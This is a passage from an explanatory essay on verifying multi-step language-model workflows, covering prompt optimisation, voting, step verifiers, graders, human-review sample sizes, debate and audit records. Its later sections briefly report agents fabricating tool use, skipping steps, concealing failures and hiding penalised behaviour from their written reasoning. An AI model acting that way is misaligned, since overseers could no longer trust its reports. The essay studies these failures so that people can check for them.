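When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the second set. During the search, it also builds on other versions, because always building on the current best one tends to get the search stuck. A version that does best on even one example can stay in the pool, so a prompt that handles the couple who disagree could be kept despite a poor average. On four tasks with a small model, Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building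 on the best version.

In one workflow, a step wrote a second search query after the first search had found part of an answer. The rough prompt for this step was a single line. GEPA's version fills most of a page and includes advice not to paraphrase the question. Under its instructions, for example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. A designer who read enough failures could have arrived at the same advice.

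With GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores out of 100 changed as follows:

| Task | Rough prompts | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 38.0 | 69.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 47.8 | 52.7 |
| Checking claims against several documents | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Using an outside model without revealing private data | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 49.3 | 59.3 |
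| Mathematics from LiveBench | 58.2 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 65.2 |

The first task accounts for about 42% of the average gain. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so ten points on it equals three problems. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that adjusts both instructions and examples, reached an average of 58.7. The comparison doesn't include prompts that a skilled person had refined for a few days, so it doesn't show how much of a good designer's work GEPA can replace.

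With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's budget was between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task. Most of these runs only compared versions of the prompts. By the time GEPA found its best prompts, it had used between 79 and 737 runs to rewrite them. GEPA reuses the same examples for many runs, so a designer needs fewer labelled examples than runs. But if the metric compares outputs with correct answers, someone has to supply one for every example.

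An optimiser can also make a workflow worse. A variant of GEPA that combines steps from different versions raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average slightly further, to 66.4, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's score for following instructions from 36.9 to 28.2. The designer therefore needs test cases the optimiser has never used.

Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, reused unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so switching models doesn't necessarily require new prompts. But the designer now has to maintain long prompts that nobody on the staff wrote, and someone should still read them for contradictory instructions.

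### Deciding what to score

An optimiser can make a prompt worse as easily as it can make it better, depending on the metric it is given. As a stress test for prompts, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the metric to look for additions to a mathematics prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini do worse without changing the task. The optimiser added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, and in most responses the model ended with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer.

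A bad metric is usually harder to spot. Suppose the library scores each row by whether its position matches the one a staff member gave. A prompt that dropped every writer's conditions could still score perfectly, because nobody scored the conditions. Someone has to ask how the workflow could score well and still mislead the council.

Human graders can also explain their judgments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding these written explanations to the training examples, where the model that rewrites the prompts can read them. A reviewer who rejects a row with the comment "she would accept this if you opened on Sundays" gives that model more information than one who only rejects it.

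### Searching for the steps

GEPA changes the prompts but not the order of the steps. *AFlow* (2024) describes a program that searches for the steps as well, representing each workflow as code. A model proposes a change to the code, such as an extra review or a vote between several answers, and the program runs the new workflow on examples and records its score. It then continues from one of the more promising versions, using its record of which changes helped.

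This removes much of the work of comparing arrangements, but the designer still has to decide why a step should exist. A workflow doesn't score higher on accuracy for producing a table that a councillor can inspect, or for keeping names and addresses out of the second prompt. If one long prompt scores as well as the library's two steps, the search may drop the table. To keep it, the designer would have to make it a fixed requirement before the search begins.

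### Training a model to check each step

A step-level verifier is a model trained to judge whether each step in a piece of work is correct. The best-known early example comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People supplied about 800,000 labels for individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a model to predict these labels. Such a verifier can choose the best of many attempted solutions or identify the step where a solution went wrong.

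Few organisations could pay for 800,000 labels, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used a model to finish each partial solution several times. The last step of the partial solution counts as good if the attempts often reach the known answer, and as bad if they almost never do. People no longer label the steps, but they still have to supply the final answers.

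The automatic labels also measure something slightly different, which is whether a step leads to the right answer. In the cookie problem, for example, the model recovered from a wrong number of cookies sold, so an automatic method could label that wrong step as good. This matters to a reviewer who wants every figure in the trace to be true, though it may not matter to someone who wants only the right total.

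Mathematics is also a convenient subject because its answers are easy to compare. The library's one-page summary has no answer key, so if the workflow were finished ten times from the same table, someone would have to judge ten pages.

### Graders and changing standards

When a task has no answer key, a designer can use a model grader, a model that applies written criteria to an output and returns a score or a verdict. The grader doesn't need training on thousands of labels. Someone writes the criteria, grades a sample by hand, and compares those grades with the model's. If the grades agree often enough, the model grades the rest.

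Handing checking to a model seems to require people to know their criteria before they start grading. However, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people's criteria change as they grade outputs, because grading helps them work out what the criteria should be.

At the library, a reviewer might begin by accepting the label "objects" for anyone who dislikes the earlier closing. After twenty letters, several writers have offered to agree to the earlier closing in return for Sunday opening, and the reviewer decides that they need a separate category. If the designer has already used the first twenty grades to approve a model grader or guide an optimiser, that grader or optimiser will still follow the reviewer's old standard.

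The reviewer's new standard is probably better, so freezing the criteria at the start would be a mistake. A better approach is to grade a first batch to settle the criteria, then regrade that batch before using it to test anything. The model grader takes over the repetitive grading, but people still have to notice when the criteria are wrong, and they can do that only if they keep reading some outputs.

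### A million steps by voting

Another way to check a step is to run it several times and compare the results. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

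Each call to GPT-4.1 Mini gave the model the rules, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The program repeated the call until one response was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that response to the next step. The run took over three million calls and finished without a wrong move.

The voting arithmetic assumes that calls are independent. Let *p* be the chance that one response is right, and *k* the lead that an answer needs to win. In the worst case, all the wrong responses agree with one another, and the right answer wins with probability:

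*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of an error-free run. For the 20-disk puzzle, the results are:

| Chance that one response is right | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | Almost 0% | 34% | 98.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 97.6% |

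Without voting, even a model that was right on 99.9% of steps would have almost no chance of finishing. The required lead grows slowly with the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a job of 1,000 steps needs a lead of three for a 95% chance of success, and the million-step job needs a lead of four. Removing errors at every step can keep them from accumulating over a long workflow.

The program also discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). In long responses, the model often repeated the same reasoning. About 10% of responses over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The first two votes were both wrong on fewer steps when the program discarded faulty responses than when it repaired their format.

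This experiment depended heavily on what people already knew. Every prompt included a rule for choosing the next move, so the model only had to apply it. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's reliability on 10,000 random steps without anyone labeling them. The position of the disks also contained everything the next call needed, so no context could be lost between calls.

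A few lines of ordinary code would solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long plan, separately from whether they can devise one, and the puzzle is a fair test of that. The models often suggested the same rule when the researchers didn't supply it, but the puzzle is famous, so this is weak evidence of how well they would divide a job that nobody has divided before.

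The researchers also had the model break down multiplication problems itself. It repeatedly split each problem into two simpler ones and voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The results are promising, but long multiplication is another task with a well-known method.

Voting also works only if a program can compare the answers. The library could vote on the position column, which allows only a few exact words, but two good summaries will almost never match word for word. A model could judge whether two summaries mean the same thing, but the designer would then have to find out how often that model was wrong.

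### When worker and checker make the same mistakes

One of the million steps took 18 votes to settle. The program listed the disks in each stack from bottom to top, and in the wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook the first disk in one list for the top one. Two of these responses gave the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers. That may have helped the right answer win.

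Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the library's model turns "I do not object" into "I object" in 60% of its calls, a single call is right 40% of the time, but a vote that runs until one answer leads by three is right only 23% of the time. One such step is enough to spoil a long run, even if all the other steps are reliable.

A separate checker has the same problem if the same things are hard for it. Suppose the worker is wrong 10% of the time, and the checker passes every right output and catches 80% of the wrong ones. About 2.2% of the outputs it passes are then wrong. If the checker is a similar model and catches only 30% of this worker's mistakes, the figure is 7.2%. Adding a second checker that misses the same mistakes would not change that figure. If the second checker also caught 30% of the mistakes but its misses were unrelated to the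 first's, the figure would fall to about 5.2%.

Tests with planted errors may miss this. Singh and Pawar gave five models the first agent's output from their financial pipeline without any source documents. The models caught between 51% and 87% of the planted errors. They did better on altered percentages, which were often absurd, than on altered amounts of money, many of which remained plausible. A worker's own mistakes are plausible enough for a model to have written them, so a similar checker may well catch fewer of these. The experiment didn't measure that, because a program made the errors.

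Retrying until the checker approves can add to the problem, because the checker gets several chances to approve a wrong answer. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a workflow in which GPT-5.4 Mini answered questions about financial reports. A stronger OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback for up to nine revisions. On a set of difficult questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.9 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached 0.9 in a later round.

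Harder questions also take more rounds, so the retries may not have caused the whole difference. Retries are not always harmful, either. When the researchers required a perfect score, 238 answers first reached it in the second round or later, and only 2 of those were wrong.

A designer can make shared mistakes less likely by giving the checker different information, such as the original Polish letter. A model from another company may help too, although it could have learned the same misconceptions from similar text. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes. To find out whether any of this has worked, people have to judge some of the outputs the checker approved. A program can count how often two models agree, but someone has to supply the right answers before it can count how often both are wrong.

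### How many answers people must judge

Cho and Sun address this problem with a theorem about the minimum number of human judgements needed. In their setting, an organisation wants to release some answers without review and send the rest to an expert. It sets a tolerance, α, for the share of released answers that may be wrong. Before releasing any, it has experts judge some of the workflow's answers as right or wrong, and uses their judgements to choose a release rule.

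The organisation wants two guarantees. If the chosen rule exceeds the tolerance, the released work is unsafe, and the chance of this must be at most δ. If a safe rule exists that would automate the desired share of the work, the chance of failing to reach that share must be at most η. "Safe" here means that the rule's error rate is below the tolerance by a margin of at least Δ. The number of expert judgements must then be at least:

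a constant × (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/η)) ÷ Δ²

The constant depends only on the tolerance. Halving the margin therefore multiplies the requirement by about four. With a tolerance of 5% and a 10% chance of failure for each guarantee, the expression in Cho and Sun's proof gives these minimums:

| Actual error rate of the safe rule | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 360 |
| 4% | About 1,560 |
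| 4.5% | About 6,460 |

The proof compares two situations. In both, the worker always writes the same answer and the checker always approves it. The only difference is how often experts would judge that answer wrong, which is just under the tolerance in one and just over it in the other. Unlabelled runs would look identical in both, however many there were, so only expert judgements can tell the situations apart. Choosing more cleverly which answers experts judge doesn't avoid the limit, because the theorem covers methods that use each judgement to choose the next answer.

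The result rests on several assumptions:

- Tasks are independent and come from the same source before and after release, and there are too many for experts to judge them all.
- The models, their prompts and the rest of the workflow stay fixed.
- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the expert's judgement settles which.
- Nothing else is known about quality, so the guarantees have to hold even if the checker's scores mean nothing.

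The last assumption excludes a lot of useful evidence, such as a program's check of a sum or a record of how the checker performed on similar work. Cho and Sun suggest using such records in future research. The theorem gives a limit for the worst case, so an organisation with other good evidence might safely use fewer judgements.

Other assumptions make the problem look easier than it is. If experts change their criteria during the pilot, as Shankar and colleagues suggest they will, the early judgements measure a different error rate from the later ones. If the margin is two percentage points, changing the verdict on 2% of the answers from right to wrong would use all of it. The guarantee also no longer holds after a model update, because the judgements describe the old workflow.

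Cho and Sun tested their method on 8,495 financial questions. They allowed a 5% error rate and tried three passing scores for the checker. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved no release rule in 27 of 30 trials and automated 2.5% of the work on average. With 5,000 judgements, it automated 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

It needed so many judgements partly because it spread its pilot runs across all three passing scores. It usually approved the strictest setting in the end, but few answers reached that score, so few of the judgements were about that setting. Directing judgements to where they are most useful might reduce the number needed. Ye and colleagues' method for doing this with survey questions saved up to 22.7% of the human answers in a simulation, but far less in their real survey.

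The study also tested a rule that used no human judgements and released an answer once the checker had scored it at least 0.95 five times in a row. This automated 76.9% of the work with an error rate of 5.7% (44 wrong answers out of 769), which Cho and Sun count as a violation. A rule with a true error rate of 5% could easily produce that many errors by chance. This rule may therefore have been acceptable, but an organisation without human judgements could not have known whether it was.

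The researchers judged the answers with the benchmark's answer key and a revised grading program instead of a panel of experts. They checked the results against the reports with the help of an AI coding tool and examined ambiguous cases themselves. The figure of 5,000 therefore doesn't account for experts' time or disagreements. If judging an answer takes as long as producing one, and the pilot questions didn't need answering anyway, the organisation recovers its effort only after about 20,700 more questions.

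This could be a good investment for a government department that answers 100,000 similar letters a year, provided it doesn't change its model every few months. The library has only 60 letters, so it would run out long before it had judged enough answers to stop reading them.

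## What checked steps say about the final answer

Suppose the library's finished page lists 42 of 60 letters as objecting to the earlier closing. A reviewer has read the doubtful rows of the table and ten others, and a program has counted the objections. The head librarian did none of this work, but she has to tell the council what the page shows. As the interpreter, she needs to know how far the checks support the number.

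If every step turned its input into a correct output, and the steps are sufficient to answer the question, then the final answer is correct. This argument is valid, so any doubt must concern its two premises. Reviewers gather evidence for the first by reading rows of the workflow's data, but this doesn't test the second, which depends on the designer's choice of steps.

A few checks give only limited support even to the first premise. Suppose each of the five steps is 95% reliable, and a reviewer passes every correct output and catches 70% of the wrong ones. An output that passes is then correct about 98% of the time. If the reviewer checks only the table and passes it, the chance that all five outputs are correct rises from 77% to 80%. If the reviewer checks and passes all five outputs, that chance rises to 92%.

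The interpreter also has to allow for the possibility that the steps are all right but not enough to answer the question. If she is 92% sure that every step was right and 90% sure that the steps are enough, she can be at least 82% sure of the answer, because the two chances of failure add up to at most 18%. Even if perfect checks made her certain that every step was right, this minimum would rise only to 90%.

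### Ought's attempt to supervise the process

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made the fullest attempt to put this argument into practice. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who worked there, argued in 2022 for supervising a model's process instead of its outcomes. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gives long-range forecasting as an example. Users of a forecast can't wait decades to find out whether it was right, so they have to judge the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind it. A model that learns only from people's ratings of its forecasts may learn to produce forecasts that look good but have faults that are hard to measure.

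Ought's remedy was to have models carry out steps that people could understand and check. Critics asked why a company would keep its steps understandable if training the whole system for results worked better. Ought accepted that the pressure to train for results was real. Another critic doubted that a process with thousands of parts would be easier to predict than a system trained for one known outcome.

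Reppert and colleagues tested a way of building such processes. A developer starts with a simple workflow, runs it on cases with known answers, uses the trace to find the step that failed, improves that step and repeats. They applied this method to questions about research papers, mostly with an OpenAI model from 2022. In the starting version, a program picked the most relevant paragraph and the model answered using that paragraph.

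| Task | Answers tested | Starting version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The traces were useful for finding faults. On the question about treatment adherence, 80% of the starting version's errors were answers that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. All 51 of these errors happened because the program had picked the wrong paragraph. The model's answer was correct for the paragraph it was given, so a reviewer who checked the answer against only that paragraph would have approved it.

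The traces also showed that sensible steps may contribute little. For the placebo question, the researchers modelled one part of the workflow on their own reasoning: list the groups in the trial, then ask whether any had received a placebo. Another part asked the question about each paragraph and combined the answers. Almost all the improvement came from the second part. The part based on human reasoning kept returning "unclear", because whenever it found a possible placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in. A keyword search scored 94% on the same question, though it described the placebo poorly.

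In this work, the person supervising the steps always had the correct answers. The experiments therefore show that a trace can help developers repair a workflow when they know its answer is wrong. The head librarian doesn't have the answer and has to infer it from steps that look right, which the experiments don't show is possible.

In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new company that took most of its staff, and that it expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Elicit, which makes a research assistant, had raised $9 million.

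Stuhlmüller and Byun, who now run Elicit, discussed what had become of the idea in a 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller described asking several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a cancer drug. When he asked how many they had read, models answered that they had not analysed 100. He blames training that rewards outputs without checking the process. This was an informal trial by someone who sells an alternative, but anyone can repeat it.

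Elicit has the agent write a short program, in a restricted language, that applies the same steps to every paper. This can guarantee that the steps ran, but not that the model judged each paper correctly or that the designer or agent chose the right steps. Stuhlmüller regards it as an open question whether checking the process will prove better than checking the output more thoroughly. Byun said that going through a trace in order is inefficient and doesn't scale, and that she would like more independent checks, such as seeing how a conclusion changes when an input does.

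### Right steps, wrong answer

The library wanted to tell the council how many people objected, but its table contains no names. Suppose the model labelled 42 letters as objections, the program counted them, and the model copied the number to the page, all correctly. If one resident wrote four of those letters and 38 other people wrote one each, only 39 people objected. The statement "42 people object" is then wrong even though every step was correct, because no step checked whether two letters came from the same person.

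A reviewer could read all 60 rows without discovering this. Someone who answered the original question from the letters, without the table, would probably notice the same signature on more than one. It therefore helps to have a person answer the whole question for a small sample without following the workflow's steps. The designer could then give each writer a code number so the program can count people without seeing their names.

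Some evidence from language models suggests that correct steps don't ensure a correct final answer. Reppert and colleagues cite research on questions that combine several facts. Models got about 40% of these questions wrong even when they could answer every sub-question correctly. Writing out their reasoning narrowed the gap, and asking themselves follow-up questions narrowed it further. The models were old, and the figure is not an error rate for workflows that pass the sub-answers on to a later step. But combining correct answers can itself go wrong, so it needs its own check.

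The interpreter can also add an error after the last step. If the head librarian tells the council that 70% of residents oppose the change, she is claiming more than the letters show, since people who don't mind an earlier closing rarely write in about it. To support her claim, she would need a survey rather than a check of the table.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

In other cases a step is wrong, but checking the steps doesn't reveal which one. Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, a proposed method for supervising models on questions too hard for the human judge. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and each can attack a particular step in the other's argument, so the judge needs to examine only the disputed step.

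In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to the problem. In the summary that opens the audio version, BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, they add that the problem may also limit a related scheme in which a model learns from people who split hard questions into easier ones.

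Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Each step is then 99% likely to be right. A judge who could recognise the error on sight and checked ten random steps would have a 10% chance of finding it. A judge who couldn't recognise it would approve all 100 steps. The honest debater can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

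Rerunning an ordinary workflow until a reviewer approves can favour errors that the reviewer can't see, even without a dishonest debater. This may have happened with Cho and Sun's financial answers.

Theorists have since designed a debate that makes hiding a flaw less useful. One model splits a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The first model must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If it can't locate the flaw in its own argument, it can't identify which estimate to challenge.

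The proof guarantees a win for an honest model only if the right answer has an argument that survives small errors in these estimates, and nobody knows how many hard questions have one. One researcher who admired the proof thought it should not greatly change anyone's view of the danger to methods that split up tasks. Another replied that the proof should matter to most people who had worried about the problem, because the remaining question is whether the honest side can always win.

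The condition gives interpreters a reason to prefer conclusions that would hold despite a few undetected errors. Suppose 45 of the library's rows came from clear letters in English, and the reviewer checked ten of them and found no mistakes. If ten of the 45 rows were wrong, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no mistakes in that sample. So the exact figure of 42 objections is uncertain. The claim that most of the letters are objections is much safer, because it would still be true if 11 of the 42 were mistakes.

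### Whether the model used what it wrote

Reppert and colleagues explain why it is hard to verify that a model's reasoning produced its answer when one call writes both. The model may have reached the answer in some other way and written a plausible account alongside it, though a reviewer who reads the reasoning usually assumes that it produced the answer. If a second call writes the answer after receiving only the reasoning, and has no other way to work out the answer, the reasoning must have played a part.

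Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* (2023) tested whether splitting a question into simpler sub-questions makes the reasoning more faithful. The models answered the sub-questions in separate contexts, so they could not draw on the rest of the prompt when answering each one. This improved several measures of faithfulness compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy sometimes came close to that of the ordinary method.

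That result predates reasoning models, and even with separate calls, a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of using the text it receives. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (2026), a position paper with a small feasibility study, describes ways agents bypass the process they should follow, such as relying on outdated knowledge from training, skipping critical steps and fabricating tool use. An accuracy score can hide all of these, because the agent may still give the right answer.

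Other recent work gives little reason to accept an agent's account of itself without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions and their reports concealed failures. In the Elicit interview, the host describes a further risk, from research on training. If developers penalise a model for bad behaviour that appears in its reasoning, the model may continue the behaviour but stop mentioning it. Reasoning that shows no bad behaviour would then be weaker evidence that the model had behaved well.

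Some companies also don't show users the full reasoning. Stuhlmüller points out that users can still see the agent's tool calls, which are its requests to search, open a file or run a program. If a log of these calls shows that the agent never opened a paper's methods section, a reader has good reason to doubt its claims about the methods. The log has to come from the program that ran the tools, since an agent's own list of what it read could be as unreliable as its other claims.

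A log of tool calls shows what text the agent received, but not whether the agent used it. The designer can test this by changing an intermediate output and rerunning the later steps. If the library's designer changes the count from 42 to 22 and the page still describes a large majority, the last steps are not relying on the count. This is a version of the independent check that Byun recommends. It doesn't require interpreting the model's reasoning, but it tests only the changes someone thought to make.

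### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

At the library, the designer may have accepted a rough prompt for step 2 because a reviewer would read the rows. The reviewer checked each row against its letter and assumed the designer had worked out what the table needed to contain. The head librarian assumed the number was right because a colleague had approved the table. All three acted reasonably, but none of them asked whether the 42 letters represented 42 people.

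One person in all three roles might have missed this too, but would at least have known that nobody had checked it. When the roles are separate, "reviewed" can mean anything from a full reading to a glance at the format. The reviewer should state what the check covered, and one named person should be responsible for making sure the steps answer the question.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that verification is still needed when people stop watching each step. Someone has to set the agent's permissions, decide where it must stop, judge the result and repair any damage. If nobody has assigned this work, the user tends to end up doing it, often after the action has taken effect.

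They examined 63 public papers, technical documents and similar sources about AI agents to see how visible these arrangements are. The table shows how many clearly described each function.

| Function | Sources that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| The tools an agent acts through | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
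| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one person coded the sources, so agreement between coders couldn't be measured. The researchers also chose sources for their technical detail, so the counts don't represent agents in general. Many more sources partly described these functions. For example, 40 mentioned a check without making its timing or purpose clear. The systems may also have controls that the sources left out. The audit does support the narrower point that an outsider can often learn what an agent did without learning who judged it.

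Responsibility is harder to assign when the steps belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. An organisation can inspect and change its own agents, but it is less able to do so with agents run under shared rules, and less able still with those on the open internet. If a contractor translated the library's letters, the library might have no right to see the prompt that turned "I do not object" into "I object".

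Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to make effective human oversight possible. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs and stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse its outputs. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

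These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A summary of letters about library hours would almost certainly fall outside both groups.

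Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must do with little regard for whether they realistically can. Reviewers often miss errors even when they have a trace and time to read it, so an override button is useful only if the reviewer can tell when to press it. An organisation could appoint a trained overseer without anyone asking whether the steps suffice.

### What to keep from a run

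A later reader, such as a councillor or an auditor, can't ask the model what happened and may not be able to find the reviewer. The record has to contain enough for that reader to judge both the steps and the checks.

Reppert and colleagues built ICE, a tool for tracing workflows. It automatically records the prompts, settings, outputs and intermediate values of every call, and displays them beside the code that made the call. It works for runs with thousands of calls. These records cover what the steps did, but someone still has to record who checked them and what the checks involved.

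Shi and DiFranzo recommend stating who or what made each check, what evidence it used, how that evidence differed from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. A reviewer who read the original Polish letter gives the reader a reason for confidence that a reviewer who read only the model's translation doesn't. Combining their advice with the problems above gives a fairly short list:

| What to record | What a later reader can judge from it |
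|---|---|
| The original question, and what the designer knows the steps leave out | Whether the steps could answer the question |
| The model version, prompts, settings and code | Whether a new run would be comparable |
| Each step's exact input and output, with a program's log of tool calls | What each step received and did |
| Rejected attempts and human edits | How the approved version came about |
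| Each check, with the name of the person or program, the evidence used and the verdict | What "approved" meant |
| The outputs that nobody checked | Where an error is most likely to remain |
| The permissions that the workflow had, and any effects outside it | Whether it stayed within its authority and what may need repair |
| The final claim, who is responsible for it and how to challenge it | Who has to answer for a mistake |

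Few readers need the whole record. A developer looking for a fault needs the full inputs and outputs, while a resident who thinks the library misread her letter needs only the row about her and the name of someone who can correct it. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the same record, linked by a common identifier. They also warn that keeping everything creates privacy risks, so the record needs limits on who may read it and how long it is kept.

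At the library, the writers' code numbers can link the table to the letters, and the list that matches codes to names can stay in a locked file. If a resident complains that the library counted her as an objector even though she wrote in support of the earlier closing, a member of staff can look up her code, compare her letter with its row and see whether anyone had checked that row. If the row is wrong, the library can correct the count and send the council a new page.
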